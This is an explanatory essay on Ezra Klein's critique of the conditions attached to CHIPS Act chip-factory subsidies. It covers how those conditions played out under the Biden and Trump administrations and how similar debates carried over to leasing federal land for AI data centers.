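# Ezra Klein's "Everything-Bagel Liberalism", the CHIPS Act Conditions and AI Policy

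## What Klein argued and what the CHIPS Act conditions were

In his New York Times column *The Problem With Everything-Bagel Liberalism* (April 2, 2023), Ezra Klein gave the name "everything-bagel liberalism" to the habit of adding so many worthy goals to one public project that it becomes slow, costly or impossible. His main federal example was the CHIPS Act, the 2022 US law that, among other things, provided $39 billion to subsidize semiconductor factories (fabs) in the United States. Klein thought the Commerce Department had attached too many conditions to that money. A condition is anything a recipient must do, promise or plan for to receive public support. The dispute has since spread to AI, where governments offering land, money and computing time have to decide what to ask for in return.

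Klein's bagel metaphor comes from the film *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, in which someone puts literally everything on a bagel and it turns into a black hole. Klein likes ordinary everything bagels because they have just enough toppings, and he likewise did not object to a program with two or three aims.

### Why Congress paid for fabs

The United States invented the semiconductor industry and then lost most of the manufacturing. Its share of world capacity fell from 37 percent in 1990 to 12 percent in 2020, according to Semiconductor Industry Association figures that Klein cited. The association also estimated that building and running a fab for ten years costs about 30 percent more in the United States than in Taiwan, South Korea or Singapore. Klein pointed out that the association was lobbying for subsidies at the time, but reporters at the Times had also found that the Taiwanese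 manufacturer TSMC might pay at least four times as much to build its new fab in Arizona as it would at home.

Another concern was dependence on Taiwan, whose factories supplied more than a third of the new computing power that the world added each year and dominated production of the most advanced chips. An earthquake or a Chinese invasion could cut off that supply. The most advanced chips go largely into AI systems and cloud computing, and the Biden administration had already banned their sale to Chinese customers. Seventeen Republican senators backed the final bill. The package totaled $52.7 billion, according to *CHIPS Program Office Launches Notice of Funding Opportunity* (2023), a fact sheet from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that ran the program. Most of the money that didn't go to chip factories went to research and workforce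 development.

On February 28, 2023, the department released its funding notice, NIST's *CHIPS Incentives Program* (2023), a 75-page document on what companies had to submit and how officials would judge it. Matthew Yglesias objected before Klein did. On March 13, in Slow Boring's *Does Joe Biden mean what he says on industrial policy?*, he complained about environmental review, wage rules, minority- and women-owned contractors, consultation with unions, the recovery of windfall profits, and child care. Yglesias argued that if a domestic chip industry is strategically vital, other causes have to give way. If it isn't, officials may as well spend the money Congress left them on things they care about. He wanted the administration to act as if the industry was vital, which he guessed was Biden's view. By Yglesias's own account, in Slow Boring's *Every policy objective, all the time, all at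 once*, that column annoyed some White House staff but otherwise got little attention. Klein's column, which had similar themes and a catchphrase, became widely known.

### The argument, from an apartment building to a fab

Klein started with Tahanan, a building of 145 studio apartments for chronically homeless people in San Francisco. It took three years to build and cost less than $400,000 a unit. Affordable housing in the city typically takes six years or longer and costs $600,000 to $700,000 a unit, according to the Terner Center for Housing Innovation at Berkeley. Klein argued that Tahanan was faster and cheaper because private money paid for construction, so the developer avoided the rules that come with public money. One such rule steers work to contractors with less than $7 million in average annual revenue, but San Francisco has few capable small contractors with time to spare, so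 the same ones end up on many projects. The developer, the Housing Accelerator Fund, estimated that requirements like this would add six to nine months and millions of dollars to a building of Tahanan's size.

Other factors complicate the comparison. A 2017 state law let Tahanan skip discretionary review, so its approvals took four months. A factory built the apartments above the ground floor as modules, which saved time and money and infuriated some local unions. Either factor could explain much of the difference. The private money also came with conditions. Charles and Helen Schwab gave $50 million but required the developer to finish in under three years and for under $400,000 a unit. Tahanan is therefore poor evidence against conditions in general, but better evidence against conditions that slow a project or raise its cost.

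Klein next argued that the burdens of separate rules add up. Each rule usually has a decent purpose and a bearable burden, and a city or a department can defend any one of them on its own. But officials who add rules rarely delete old ones. He saw the same pattern in California's high-speed rail and in the buy-American provisions and labor standards of the Inflation Reduction Act, the 2022 climate law.

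To explain why this matters more for chips than for apartments, Klein relied on Adam Ozimek, chief economist at the Economic Innovation Group. Ozimek told him that when a highway costs too much, the government spends more and the highway still gets built. But an industry that has to compete globally has "something pass/fail about it". A fab that costs too much to run loses its customers to Taiwan or South Korea, and then the subsidy has achieved little. Ozimek thought this was the wrong setting for pursuing "seven or eight other goals".

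This is the most important step, and Klein didn't quantify it. He estimated the delay and cost for a San Francisco apartment building, but for a fab he wrote only that many of the rules seemed likely to raise costs. The size of the increase matters because NIST expected most grants to cover between 5 and 15 percent of a project's capital spending. Conditions that raised that spending by 10 percent could cancel out a typical grant, while a 0.1 percent increase would have little effect. Klein conceded that the everything-bagel approach is sometimes "exactly the right thing to do", but he offered no test for how many goals are too many.

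### What the department actually asked for

Klein listed the conditions with correct page numbers, but he did not distinguish between legal duties, plans that companies had to write, and suggestions. Congress imposed some of the duties, and the department added the rest. To qualify under the statute, in the U.S. Code's *Semiconductor incentives* section, a company must have made commitments to "worker and community investment", including programs to expand employment for economically disadvantaged people, and must have secured training commitments from colleges or similar institutions.

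| Condition | Status in the funding notice | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Child care | Mandatory plan for requests above $150 million in direct funding; strong encouragement below that | Department |
| Equity strategy for the workforce | Mandatory | Department, building on the statutory duty toward disadvantaged workers |
| Project labor agreement | Strong encouragement; a company without one had to file a workforce continuity plan | Department |
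| Supplier diversity | A plan to submit; the specific steps were suggestions | Department; the statute gives outreach duties to the department's own staff |
| Climate and environmental responsibility | Mandatory plan; renewable power was only encouragement | Department |
| Community investment | Mandatory commitment; transit, housing and schools were examples | Statute; the examples came from the department |

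The child care requirement became the best-known condition, and it is often misunderstood. Companies could meet it without building a child care center. In a webinar that October, NIST's *CHIPS for America* (2023), officials described four options: care on or near the site, longer hours or more capacity at existing centers, reserved places elsewhere, and financial help such as stipends. A company's child care plan had to cover construction workers as well as the people who would later run the fab.

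A project labor agreement is a contract with unions that fixes terms of employment before construction starts. The department encouraged companies to sign one, and those that did could generally expect their construction workforce plans to pass. Companies that refused had to explain how they would find enough skilled labor, avoid disputes and keep the site safe.

Klein quoted NIST's advice on suppliers, which was to divide work into smaller tasks so that small, minority-owned, veteran-owned and women-owned firms could compete for it, but he left out the qualifier "when economically feasible". He opened his list with an environmental questionnaire, which is an odd item to hold against the department. Federal law already required environmental review, and officials wanted the questionnaire early so that they could start the review sooner. The questionnaire was optional at the first stage but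 required for every full application.

Klein's list of CHIPS conditions leaves out the prevailing-wage rule, which requires contractors to pay construction workers the local standard wage, although Yglesias included it. Congress imposed that rule, as well as a ten-year bar on recipients materially expanding chip manufacturing in China, with exceptions for older kinds of chip. Klein did not list the bar either, presumably because it serves the program's purpose as he understood it. Whether an aim counts as a side goal, meaning one the program was not created for, depends on what one thinks the program is for, and Congress had written that the money should also promote "the inclusion of economically disadvantaged individuals and small businesses".

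Officials judged applications on six criteria, giving the most weight to economic and national security. The other five, including workforce development and "broader impacts", counted about equally, and officials would recommend an award only if the company had adequately addressed every one. The workforce plans could run to 30 pages and the broader-impacts section to another 30. A company could probably satisfy much of this just by writing suitable plans.

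### Raimondo's replies

Klein put his objections to Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, who said that the conditions were "not really requirements" but "nudges" toward things that would make the projects work. A few weeks earlier, the White House (2023) had praised the child care rule as a "novel requirement". Raimondo's description fits the supplier suggestions, but "requirement" is more accurate for child care above the threshold.

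The more substantial reply was about labor. Raimondo said that a new fab needs 7,000 to 9,000 workers and that unemployment in the building trades was close to zero, so companies would have to recruit women, which meant thinking about child care. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank that the White House quoted, called the child care rule a pragmatic way to find enough workers and said it was not social policy. Klein accepted that the training partnerships fit this argument, but he doubted that it explained the supplier rules or the community investments. He also asked whether Taiwanese chip firms know how to bring more women into American construction.

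In his second column, Yglesias criticized the same reply. He granted that the labor shortage was real but called it "ridiculous" to think that a federal mandate would make it easier to handle. He hoped that the child care language was empty words to please advocates or, failing that, a deliberate diversion of chip money to a good cause. He worried that officials might have persuaded themselves that no tradeoff existed. The underlying economic point is sound. In a slump, a wasteful project at least employs people who would otherwise be idle. But when almost no construction workers are idle, which was Raimondo's own premise, waste takes workers away from something useful.

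Raimondo also said that a more diverse workforce is more productive. Klein did not disagree, but he thought cost was the problem. The economics writer Noah Smith made a sharper objection in Noahpinion's *Industrial policy doesn't have to succeed right away*. He argued that the benefits of a mixed team are not evidence that mixed ownership among subcontractors has benefits, and that splitting the work among many small firms could easily make a project less efficient. He wanted the government to help women-owned businesses separately, for instance with subsidized loans.

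Raimondo argued that cost savings would come from innovation, for which the act provided $11 billion in research money. Klein was unconvinced. He thought Asian firms had first undercut American ones on manufacturing and then learned the rest inside their factories. He asked why the government shouldn't speed up environmental review and admit more skilled foreign workers. Raimondo favored both but said that both needed Congress. Klein called this an important point, and later events support it on environmental review. In October 2024 Congress amended the U.S. Code so that CHIPS support would no longer trigger federal environmental review by itself if construction had started by the end of that year, if the support was a loan or loan guarantee, or if a grant covered no more than a tenth of the project's cost.

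### From a column to an agenda

People retelling the column often leave out two points. First, Klein wrote that he was "not predicting failure" over the child care requirement and that companies building such expensive factories could figure it out. He was worried about the combined effect of the requirements. Second, he supported industrial policy, the deliberate use of government to build up chosen industries, and said he was thrilled to see it return. Smith, who liked the column, warned that opponents of industrial policy would use complaints like these to attack the whole idea. Some opponents did report Klein fairly. *Pour a Little Out for Your Neighborhood Industrial Policy Fan*, from a skeptic's newsletter at The Dispatch, included both his statement that he was "thrilled" and his remark that no single mandate need be decisive.

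Klein's account of the conditions became less precise over time. In a 2025 interview, Talk Easy's *Ezra Klein's Call for 'Abundance' in America*, he described officials telling chip companies to "put on onsite childcare", although this was only one of the options. He added that he also wants universal child care, but as a separate law rather than as part of the semiconductor project.

Klein was promoting *Abundance*, the book he published in March 2025 with Derek Thompson of The Atlantic. In a 2022 article, Thompson had named the abundance agenda, a program of removing obstacles to building and inventing what people need. Thompson said in Publishers Weekly's *A Path Forward for Liberals* that the agenda was at first mainly about medical supplies, housing and energy, and that work on the book extended it to science and technology. The book treats everything-bagel liberalism as one cause of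 scarcity, along with zoning, lawsuits and slow procedure. It is written for liberals. Gasarch observes in *Notes on Abundance* that it mostly ignores people who deny that the problems exist and criticizes those who want to solve them but obstruct their own efforts. Much of what Klein wants is deregulation of government itself, so that it can build public housing or a railway. He told Talk Easy that AI may make design cheaper but cannot get around rules that make building hard.

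Critics also objected to the wider agenda. Roosevelt Forward's *"Abundance" Thinkers Asked Many of the Right Questions in 2021* replied that Biden had mostly relied on nudges, which should suit anyone who shares progressive values but dislikes mandates. It added that the book is wary of unions when it might have seen them as a source of power for workers. Washington Monthly's *In Defense of Everything Bagel Liberalism* (2025) accepted the case for faster clean energy permits but argued that a project can fail from too few conditions as well as too many. It also argued that the CHIPS conditions turned out to be "a nothingburger" once companies had to comply with them.

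## What the conditions did to the chip program

By April 2025, when Washington Monthly called the conditions a nothingburger, the Commerce Department had signed most of its large awards. Both sides could by then base their arguments on the program's record instead of the funding notice.

### The case for each position

The critics worried about time and focus as well as money. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Yes/No*, which argued both sides of the child care rule, put their case well. Fabs take a long time to build, and Congress appropriated billions so that companies could start as soon as possible. Chipmakers have no special talent for fixing a child care shortage that generations of policymakers have failed to fix, so the country could end up with late fabs and poor child care. Republicans who had voted for chip subsidies might also lose trust and refuse to support the next bill if the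 department added goals they had not agreed to. Senator Ted Cruz and a dozen Republican colleagues protested in a letter to the administration.

Washington Monthly replied that the conditions mostly required things chipmakers needed anyway. TSMC had delayed its first Arizona fab partly because it could not find enough skilled workers. Micron, an American maker of memory chips, was building a day care center across the street from its Idaho headquarters and had bought land for another in New York. The conditions did not deter companies either. The department received about 600 statements of interest, and companies asked for far more money than it had.

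The demand for grants is weaker evidence than it looks. A statement of interest takes little effort, and companies later submitted only 103 applications. A company will also accept an expensive condition if the subsidy is worth more than the condition costs, so the oversubscription shows that the conditions did not cancel out the subsidy, but they could still have wasted a good part of it. The Micron example has a similar weakness, because if the company would have built the day care center anyway, the condition cost little but also achieved little.

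Another reply is to apply the same labor standards to everyone. Interfluidity, crediting an essay by Jeff Spross, argues that public projects look inefficient partly because private ones can treat workers worse. If every American construction site had to pay the local standard wage, every contractor would already have the payroll systems for it, and taking a federal grant would add no wage or payroll requirements. Klein's preference for universal child care through a separate law follows the same logic. For chips, universal standards would put public and private American projects on equal terms but raise the cost of both relative to Taiwan, which is the comparison that matters for Ozimek's pass/fail test. They would also have to pass Congress, and a broad child care guarantee had recently failed in the Senate.

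### Where the time went

The fullest account from inside the program is a December 2025 interview, Statecraft's *Did the CHIPS "Everything Bagel"...Work?*, with three founders of the CHIPS Program Office: director Mike Schmidt, chief investment officer Todd Fisher, and chief of staff Sara Myers. They started with no staff and awarded $34 billion in less than two and a half years. The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General (2025) counted up to $33.7 billion. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, reported a lower total in *Semiconductors* (2025), $30.9 billion for 40 projects at 19 companies, mostly because it left out a separate program for secure military chips.

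Schmidt spent hundreds of hours negotiating with companies and "probably spent 30 minutes talking about childcare." The size and timing of the awards took the longest to settle. Companies making the most advanced chips asked for a total of about $75 billion and got about $25 billion. Intel received a first draft of its preliminary terms at Thanksgiving 2023, and agreeing on them took four months.

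The hard question in the contracts, which came next, was who would bear the risk. Federal agreements normally give the government wide discretion to stop paying or to take money back, and companies about to spend billions wanted to know who would be running the office in ten years. Schmidt and Fisher spent days on this at TSMC's headquarters in Taiwan, where one of their lawyers had to explain a law against spending federal money on foreign airlines. When Schmidt asked how the contract compared with Japan's, TSMC's lawyer said that Japan had no contract and paid when the company sent evidence of its investment. Schmidt suspects that this understates what the Japanese system involves, but the contrast comes from the general law of federal spending and has little to do with child care or supplier diversity.

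Some of the department's own conditions did cause friction, mainly those on cybersecurity, operational security and the use of Chinese equipment, but few critics would call these side goals.

The interview also helps explain how the funding notice came to include so many goals, since adding one was sometimes the fastest way to finish the document. The office took about three months to write the notice and another three to negotiate it with other agencies and White House offices. NASA wanted the notice to say that the program would fund chip factories in space as well as on Earth. Schmidt said that accepting comments is the quick way through such a process, but that a team that accepts all of them loses track of its purpose. Fisher said the team felt able to accept some and move fast because it would keep its flexibility later.

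### How officials could ask for plans without enforcing them

That flexibility came from the way the office judged applications. In a typical federal grant program, reviewers award points for each criterion, officials average the scores, and the totals decide who gets the money. This method protects officials from charges of favoritism. But Schmidt worried that TSMC might fall below the cutoff for an unforeseen reason, and that officials would then have to change the rules partway through to let in a company the program could hardly do without.

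The office used holistic review instead. Applications had to meet a minimum on each of the six criteria, and officials then weighed everything together without formal scores. In a points system, the points lost for a weak child care plan can decide a close contest. Holistic review let officials push for a better plan and still fund the fab if it mattered enough to national security. GAO confirmed in its audit that officials gave security the greatest weight.

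Some plans did become commitments. NIST's *Building US Semiconductor Workforce January 2025 Update* (2025) counted nearly 20 companies investing in child care. In Oregon, where Intel was expanding, the legislature created a fund that let chip companies meet the child care requirement for construction workers by contributing money, according to The Century Foundation, a think tank that supported the rule. Micron gave an initial $500,000 to a YMCA in central New York, where it planned to invest $100 billion. Intel has claimed that each dollar it spends on child care saves it three. If that is right, the condition was cheap but probably unnecessary for Intel, which already had a financial reason to provide child care.

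Because officials had discretion, a small supplier reading the funding notice could not know which requests they would later overlook. Discretion can also let officials excuse companies for bad reasons. In ChinaTalk's *How the US Won Back Chip Manufacturing* (2026), Schmidt said that simple tools such as tax credits should be the default because of the potential for politicization and abuse, although he thought chips justified an exception.

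### Back pay for workers who had left

The prevailing-wage rule caused much more trouble than the child-care requirement, and the trouble began with a sensible bargaining tactic. Officials wanted companies to start building before their awards came through, to avoid delaying the program. If a company was already building one fab, the office would offer to fund a little of it in exchange for commitments to build a second and a third.

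But federal money brought the first fab under the Davis-Bacon Act, the 1931 law behind the rule, and the law also covered work that contractors had already finished. The company had to find out what each worker had earned, decide which trade the work belonged to, look up the local standard wage for that trade, and pay any difference, even though many of those workers had long since left.

Schmidt gave figures for this in an article that the economist Alex Tabarrok quotes at length in Marginal Revolution's *Rescind Davis Bacon* (2026). A leading-edge project might have 10,000 to 12,000 construction workers on site at its peak and 30,000 over its life, spread across more than 300 subcontractors. By the time of an award, 20,000 of those workers might have left. Tracing and paying them could add hundreds of millions of dollars to a project's costs. TSMC's first Arizona fab, which was under construction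 before the CHIPS Act passed, received $2.9 billion, so a $300 million bill would use up about a tenth of an award that size.

The rule was awkward even without the back pay. The Labor Department keeps more than 130,000 wage rates, and many fab-building tasks don't match its list of trades. When a trade is missing, the company has to request a new classification, which typically takes about 30 days to be approved, according to the CHIPS Program Office's *Davis-Bacon and Related Acts and the CHIPS and Science Act* (2025). One company that used its own employees for construction normally tied part of their pay to profits, but under the rule it had to track their hours by trade and pay part of their wages weekly.

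Tabarrok concludes that Congress should repeal the law. He guesses that companies spent as much on compliance as on the higher wages, but offers no data. Rajesh Nayak, a former Labor Department official, defends the law in *Why Prevailing Wages Matter for Abundance*. He points out that 18 of 20 peer-reviewed studies published between 2000 and 2023 found no significant effect of prevailing wages on construction costs. Wages and benefits make up only 23 percent of building costs, so a small gain in productivity can offset higher pay. He adds that the law applies retroactively because companies could otherwise avoid it by delaying their subsidy until the work was done.

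Both could be right about costs. Paying the standard wage may be cheap on a site where everyone expects it from the first day, but calculating it years later for 20,000 people who have left may be very expensive. The CHIPS program created the second situation by urging companies to start early. Nayak suggests copying the Energy Department, which ran a central compliance system for its contractors. Schmidt called the rule manageable, and Fisher admitted that the office had not foreseen the problem.

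### Rules that another body controls

Environmental review could have delayed the program more than it did. The office had published environmental assessments for some projects and saw signs that opponents might sue. Congress's October 2024 amendment then exempted most of the projects from review. Commerce announced 18 of its first 19 final awards after that, so the program's speed is weak evidence about whether chip subsidies can get through ordinary environmental review.

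Micron's site in Clay, New York, still needed a federal review because the company planned to fill more than 200 acres of wetlands. Micron has pushed back the opening of its first fab there from 2028 to 2030. The Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026) cites federal feedback on Micron's environmental plans as a reported cause of delay, though the county government blamed shortages of labor and supplies. Micron broke ground in January 2026 and then faced legal challenges.

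Schmidt's main lesson is that it matters who has discretion over a condition. Commerce wrote the child care rule and could accept less than it called for. It could not do that with prevailing wages, which the Labor Department administers, or with environmental review, where a judge may have the last word. He called that prospect "terrifying" for anyone trying to carry out industrial policy.

How much a condition delayed the program depended more on whether officials could and would give way on it than on whether it came from Congress or the Commerce Department. Congress required companies to make commitments to workers and communities, but it let Commerce judge whether those commitments were good enough, and they caused little delay. Commerce had chosen many of the security conditions itself and could have dropped them, but they still took a lot of negotiation because officials cared about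 the result.

That is a problem for the defenders, because workers and neighbors gain little from a promise that officials will drop whenever it gets in the way. It is also a problem for Klein, who spent much of his list on requirements that Commerce could relax and left out the prevailing-wage rule. His broader complaint about old rules accumulating fits the two older laws much better than it fits child care.

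### Cost, and the missing comparison

Schmidt, Fisher and Myers were judging their own work and have an interest in its reputation. But the interview is more than a defense, because they volunteered some failures, and Fisher conceded that they had not been perfect at keeping other priorities from crowding in on national security. Half an hour of a director's time is still a narrow measure of the work involved, since it leaves out the people at each company who wrote the workforce and community plans and the officials who read them.

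The wait for awards slowed some fabs. Samsung delayed full production at its new Texas fab from 2024 to 2025, reportedly in part because it was waiting for federal money, and TSMC cited uncertainty about its award as one reason for delaying its second Arizona fab. The Congressional Research Service suggests that fewer criteria might speed up reviews, but it does not estimate how much of the wait came from the social conditions. It also describes delays with other causes. Intel delayed the opening of its Ohio fab from 2026 to 2030, citing business needs and market demand. In Arizona, unions objected when TSMC wanted to bring in specialists from Taiwan, and the dispute ended in December 2023 with an agreement that reportedly included company support for training.

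Klein's main worry was cost, but there is little evidence on it. GAO found that awards covered between 4.6 and 38.8 percent of a project's expected capital spending, with a median of 14.2 percent. Of the $30.9 billion in direct funding, $296 million, or about 1 percent, was for workforce activities. That suggests a modest cost, but the figure excludes what companies themselves spent to meet the conditions. GAO did not estimate that spending or compare the cost of running a fab in Arizona with one in Taiwan.

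Nobody observed the program without its conditions, so their effect on investment is hard to isolate. Schmidt and Fisher point to more than $600 billion in announced private investment, but the conditions were only one influence on it and probably a small one. The CHIPS Act also created a 25 percent tax credit, which was larger than the typical grant and which companies could claim without negotiating with Schmidt's office. Demand for chips also rose with the AI boom, which Fisher told ChinaTalk nobody had planned for when the law passed, three months before ChatGPT appeared. Schmidt thought the boom made a huge expansion of fabs inevitable somewhere in the world, and that the CHIPS Act helped bring a good share of it to the United States. With demand that strong, companies could absorb costs that might have stopped them in a weak market.

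Comparing investment before and after the funding notice would not settle how the conditions affected the program. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, which the Congressional Research Service cites, found that chip companies began hiring in anticipation of subsidies as early as June 2021, well before the Commerce Department had written any conditions.

### What changed after January 2025

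The Arizona fabs have done well. Commerce certified TSMC's first one as complete in June 2025. It makes Nvidia's Blackwell AI chips, and Washington Monthly reported that its yield, the share of chips that work, was higher than at TSMC's plants in Taiwan. High yields lower the cost of each working chip, though they don't show that Arizona is as cheap as Taiwan overall. TSMC has raised its planned investment in Arizona from $65 billion to $165 billion. According to media reports in December 2025, it was moving the start of mass production at the second fab up from 2028 to 2027, which a company executive attributed to demand for AI.

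President Trump called the CHIPS Act a "horrible, horrible thing" in March 2025 and asked Congress to get rid of it. Congress kept the law and later raised its tax credit to 35 percent. Axios' *Commerce floats changes to CHIPS Act* (2025) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick was looking for ways to go after requirements the administration considered "woke", such as prevailing wages and child care. Axios' *Lutnick confirms CHIPS Act deals are up for renegotiation* (2025) reported that he was renegotiating awards by June. He told senators that federal money should cover 4 percent or less of a project. TSMC and Micron got under that figure by promising to invest more, and Micron received another $275 million.

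GAO's *Semiconductors* (August 2026) is the best record of what followed. Commerce had amended its agreements with 14 companies by the end of April. Nine of them agreed with the new administration to change their workforce activities. The changes included removing child care requirements, a condition that had taken Schmidt half an hour, and giving companies more freedom in how they spent training money. The prevailing-wage rule, which could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, survived because Congress had written it into the law, and the program office was still issuing instructions on it in September 2025.

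Commerce also canceled research awards worth $7.8 billion, out of the act's $11 billion for research and development. Raimondo had told Klein that this research would bring down the cost of making chips in America. GAO estimated that replacing the planned national semiconductor research center meant losing at least two years of planning time and $64.1 million, and it found no detailed plan for meeting the legal requirements for the new one.

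Meanwhile, the department began asking companies for part ownership and considering how much equity each would give in return for an award. By mid-July 2026 it had made nine more awards, bringing the total to 49 projects at 24 companies. USA Rare Earth, which is building a mine and magnet factories, gave the government shares worth $277 million for a grant of the same size. Senator Bernie Sanders had demanded equity stakes in 2022, but the Biden administration had settled for a share of unexpectedly high profits.

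The largest stake is in Intel. In August 2025 the government took 9.9 percent of the company, worth $8.9 billion at the time, in exchange for money that Intel had mostly been due to receive as it met construction and production milestones. Commerce dropped the milestones Intel had not yet met. Under the new terms, a project counts as complete once Intel has spent as much as its whole award on eligible costs, and Commerce found that Intel had already done so. All six of Intel's projects therefore officially count as complete, including the Ohio fab, which Intel was still building in June 2026.

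## AI data centers: fewer conditions or binding ones

On January 14, 2025, six days before leaving office, President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to lease federal land to companies for AI data centers. His order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), is the closest parallel in AI policy to the CHIPS funding notice. The government would supply land and quick permits instead of money, and developers would pay market rent.

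The order covered "frontier" data centers, those that could develop AI models about as capable as the best of their time. Each department was to look for at least three sites, invite bids by the end of March and pick winners by the end of June. Leases would set targets of starting construction by January 1, 2026, and running at full capacity by December 31, 2027. To help developers meet those dates, the order directed agencies to assign dedicated staff to environmental reviews and to aim to issue all construction permits by the end of 2025.

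It also listed sixteen factors for choosing winners and ten terms for the leases. These were the main conditions:

| Aim | What the order called for | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Clean power | Enough new clean generation to match the data center's use hour by hour | Lease term |
| Costs | Developer pays for environmental reviews, transmission lines, eventual removal and fair rent | Lease term |
| Labor | Plans for high standards, such as prevailing wages, apprentices and a project labor agreement | Factor in choosing winners |
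| US-made chips | An "appropriate share" of advanced chips from American fabs, or a plan to make such chips usable | Lease term |
| Smaller firms | A plan to offer spare computing power to startups and small firms | Lease term |
| Security | Technical standards to protect the site and its AI models; limits on risky investors | Lease term |
| Safety | An agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute to study and test models for serious risks | Lease term |

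Klein's complaint about the CHIPS conditions applies only partly to this list. National security was the order's first stated purpose, so it is hard to call the security and testing duties side goals. The chip condition would have brought some customers to the fabs that Congress had just subsidized. Making developers pay their own costs is closer to setting a price than to adding a goal. The terms on labor standards and help for small firms fit Klein's description better, but they mostly required plans, and the order let the two secretaries omit terms they judged contrary to national security or the public interest.

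Clean power was the condition most likely to cause delays. A company that matches its annual electricity use with clean power can buy solar power and still run on gas at night. Hourly matching rules that out, so a developer would need batteries, nuclear or geothermal plants, or gas plants that capture at least 90 percent of their carbon dioxide. The generation also had to be new and ready when the data center opened.

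### Revocation, and what followed on federal land

President Trump revoked the order in July 2025. According to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025), the order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements". That is a fair description of the climate requirements, but the DEI requirements are harder to find. None of the lease terms mentions race or sex, although the labor factor referred to standards in a separate Biden order.

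Trump's replacement was still industrial policy. *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025) directed the Commerce Department to offer loans, grants and tax incentives for large data centers and the power plants that serve them, and agencies to find or create exemptions from environmental review. In it, Trump promised "bold, large-scale industrial plans".

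The largest project to follow is at Portsmouth, a former uranium enrichment plant in Pike County, Ohio. The Energy Department announced it in March 2026, two months after Biden's target date for starting construction. SB Energy, a Japanese-owned developer, has leased the campus to OpenAI for 20 years. The contracted capacity is about 8 gigawatts, roughly the demand of six million homes, and the phases run from 2028 to 2032. *Route 23, Ohio*, an investment newsletter (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), reported that satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land but no foundations. The project also includes private land (Forster, 2026, *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County*), so it is not a pure test of building on federal land.

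Other sites are at an earlier stage:

- **Paducah, Kentucky.** The Energy Department chose the investment firm Brookfield in July 2026 to develop a $100 billion complex with its own gas plant. It expects construction to finish in 2031, according to ABC News' *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center* (2026).
- **Savannah River, South Carolina.** The department picked the contractor Amentum the same month to negotiate a lease, as reported in World Nuclear News' *Amentum selected for Savannah River AI project* (2026).
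- **Oak Ridge, Tennessee.** The department asked for proposals in October 2025, received some, and then turned them down. A spokesman told Pounds, in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, that it would concentrate on the Ohio and Kentucky leases.

None of this proves that Biden's conditions would have been harmless. Nobody ran his program, its dates were only targets, and a campus the size of Portsmouth would take years under any rules. But dropping the clean-power condition did not solve the power problem. Portsmouth is supposed to run on about 9.2 gigawatts of gas generation, and in mid-November SB Energy still described the plants as "not yet financed or constructed". The pipeline to supply them had no application on file. Bazilian and Owens (2026), in *The Federal AI Land Rush Is an Execution Test*, argue more generally that controlling a site removes one bottleneck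 but leaves leasing, environmental review, power, financing and construction to be resolved.

The Army may move faster. In March 2026 it conditionally chose Carlyle to build at Fort Bliss in Texas and CyrusOne to build at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah, at about $2 billion each. Fort Bliss is due to open in the 2027 fiscal year, which would be before Biden's deadline. Under the conditions for both projects, developers must supply their own power, achieve net-zero water use and give the Army computing power in return for the land, according to 李, in *以土地换算力*, a Chinese-language report that draws on the Financial Times.

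In November the Army offered land at nine more bases. *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* (Cook, 2026) reports that the Army will not consider a data center without a power plant. *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) adds that developers must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. Backup power for a base has little to do with training AI models. The Army presumably regards it as part of what developers provide in exchange for the land.

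### The abundance movement and AI

Before Trump replaced Biden's order, the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, had urged the administration to do so. It wanted a similar order without the clean-energy and carbon-capture requirements, plus "Special Compute Zones" on federal land for clusters of five gigawatts or more. Its objection was narrower than the White House's because it singled out the conditions most likely to delay a project. FAI argued that American dominance in AI depended on removing barriers to computing and energy.

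This is similar to Klein's reasoning about chips, but these documents do not show that he influenced it. The White House fact sheet does not mention Klein or his bagel metaphor, and Republicans were complaining about lengthy federal rules long before his column.

The links between the abundance movement and the AI industry are easier to document. The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, a hostile but detailed article from early 2026, traces many of them. Inclusive Abundance, the movement's main organizing group, lists AI among its five core policy areas and FAI among abundance organizations. The movement's 2025 conference featured Dean Ball, who now works at FAI and whom the article describes as the author of Trump's AI Action Plan. Its sponsors included Chamber of Progress, a trade association whose funders include Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Nvidia. Cheri Bustos, a former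 congresswoman who had lobbied for OpenAI and Oracle, founded a group to support the abundance agenda.

Klein and Thompson also view AI favorably. Their book opens in an imagined future where AI has brought widespread prosperity. But the abundance movement isn't united on AI. Marshall Kosloff, who hosted the 2025 conference, recalled telling someone who asked for the abundance position on AI, "We want nothing to do with that." The article acknowledges that Thompson has written about AI's downsides and that nothing in abundance thinking requires enthusiasm for it.

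These ties are a good reason to check who pays for a think tank's proposals. They are weak evidence on whether hourly clean power delays a data center, and no evidence of Klein's motives in 2023, when he was writing about chip factories and apartments.

The article's more interesting objection is that companies are already building data centers very fast, which seems to contradict the claim that the country can't build. Neighbors who want to stop a project rely on public meetings, air-quality rules and lawsuits, procedures that abundance writers often want to limit. In Memphis, Elon Musk's company xAI began running a data center before going through the permitting process. More than a dozen local officials had signed nondisclosure agreements, and some City Council members knew nothing about the company's operations.

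Klein could reply that this fits his account. The money and land are mostly private, as they were for Tahanan, the San Francisco apartment building he cites. The boom shows that rich companies can get through or around the obstacles, but that does little to help a housing charity or a public railway.

However, it does weaken the case for making federal sites as attractive as possible. Ozimek's pass/fail test for fabs doesn't apply in the same way, because a developer that dislikes the terms on federal land can go to a private site in Texas, and the United States still gets the data center. The government loses whatever the conditions would have secured, including protection against the theft of AI models. Strict terms therefore carry less risk for the industry than they did with chips, but they may also achieve less, because companies can avoid them.

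### AI Now's opposite lesson from CHIPS

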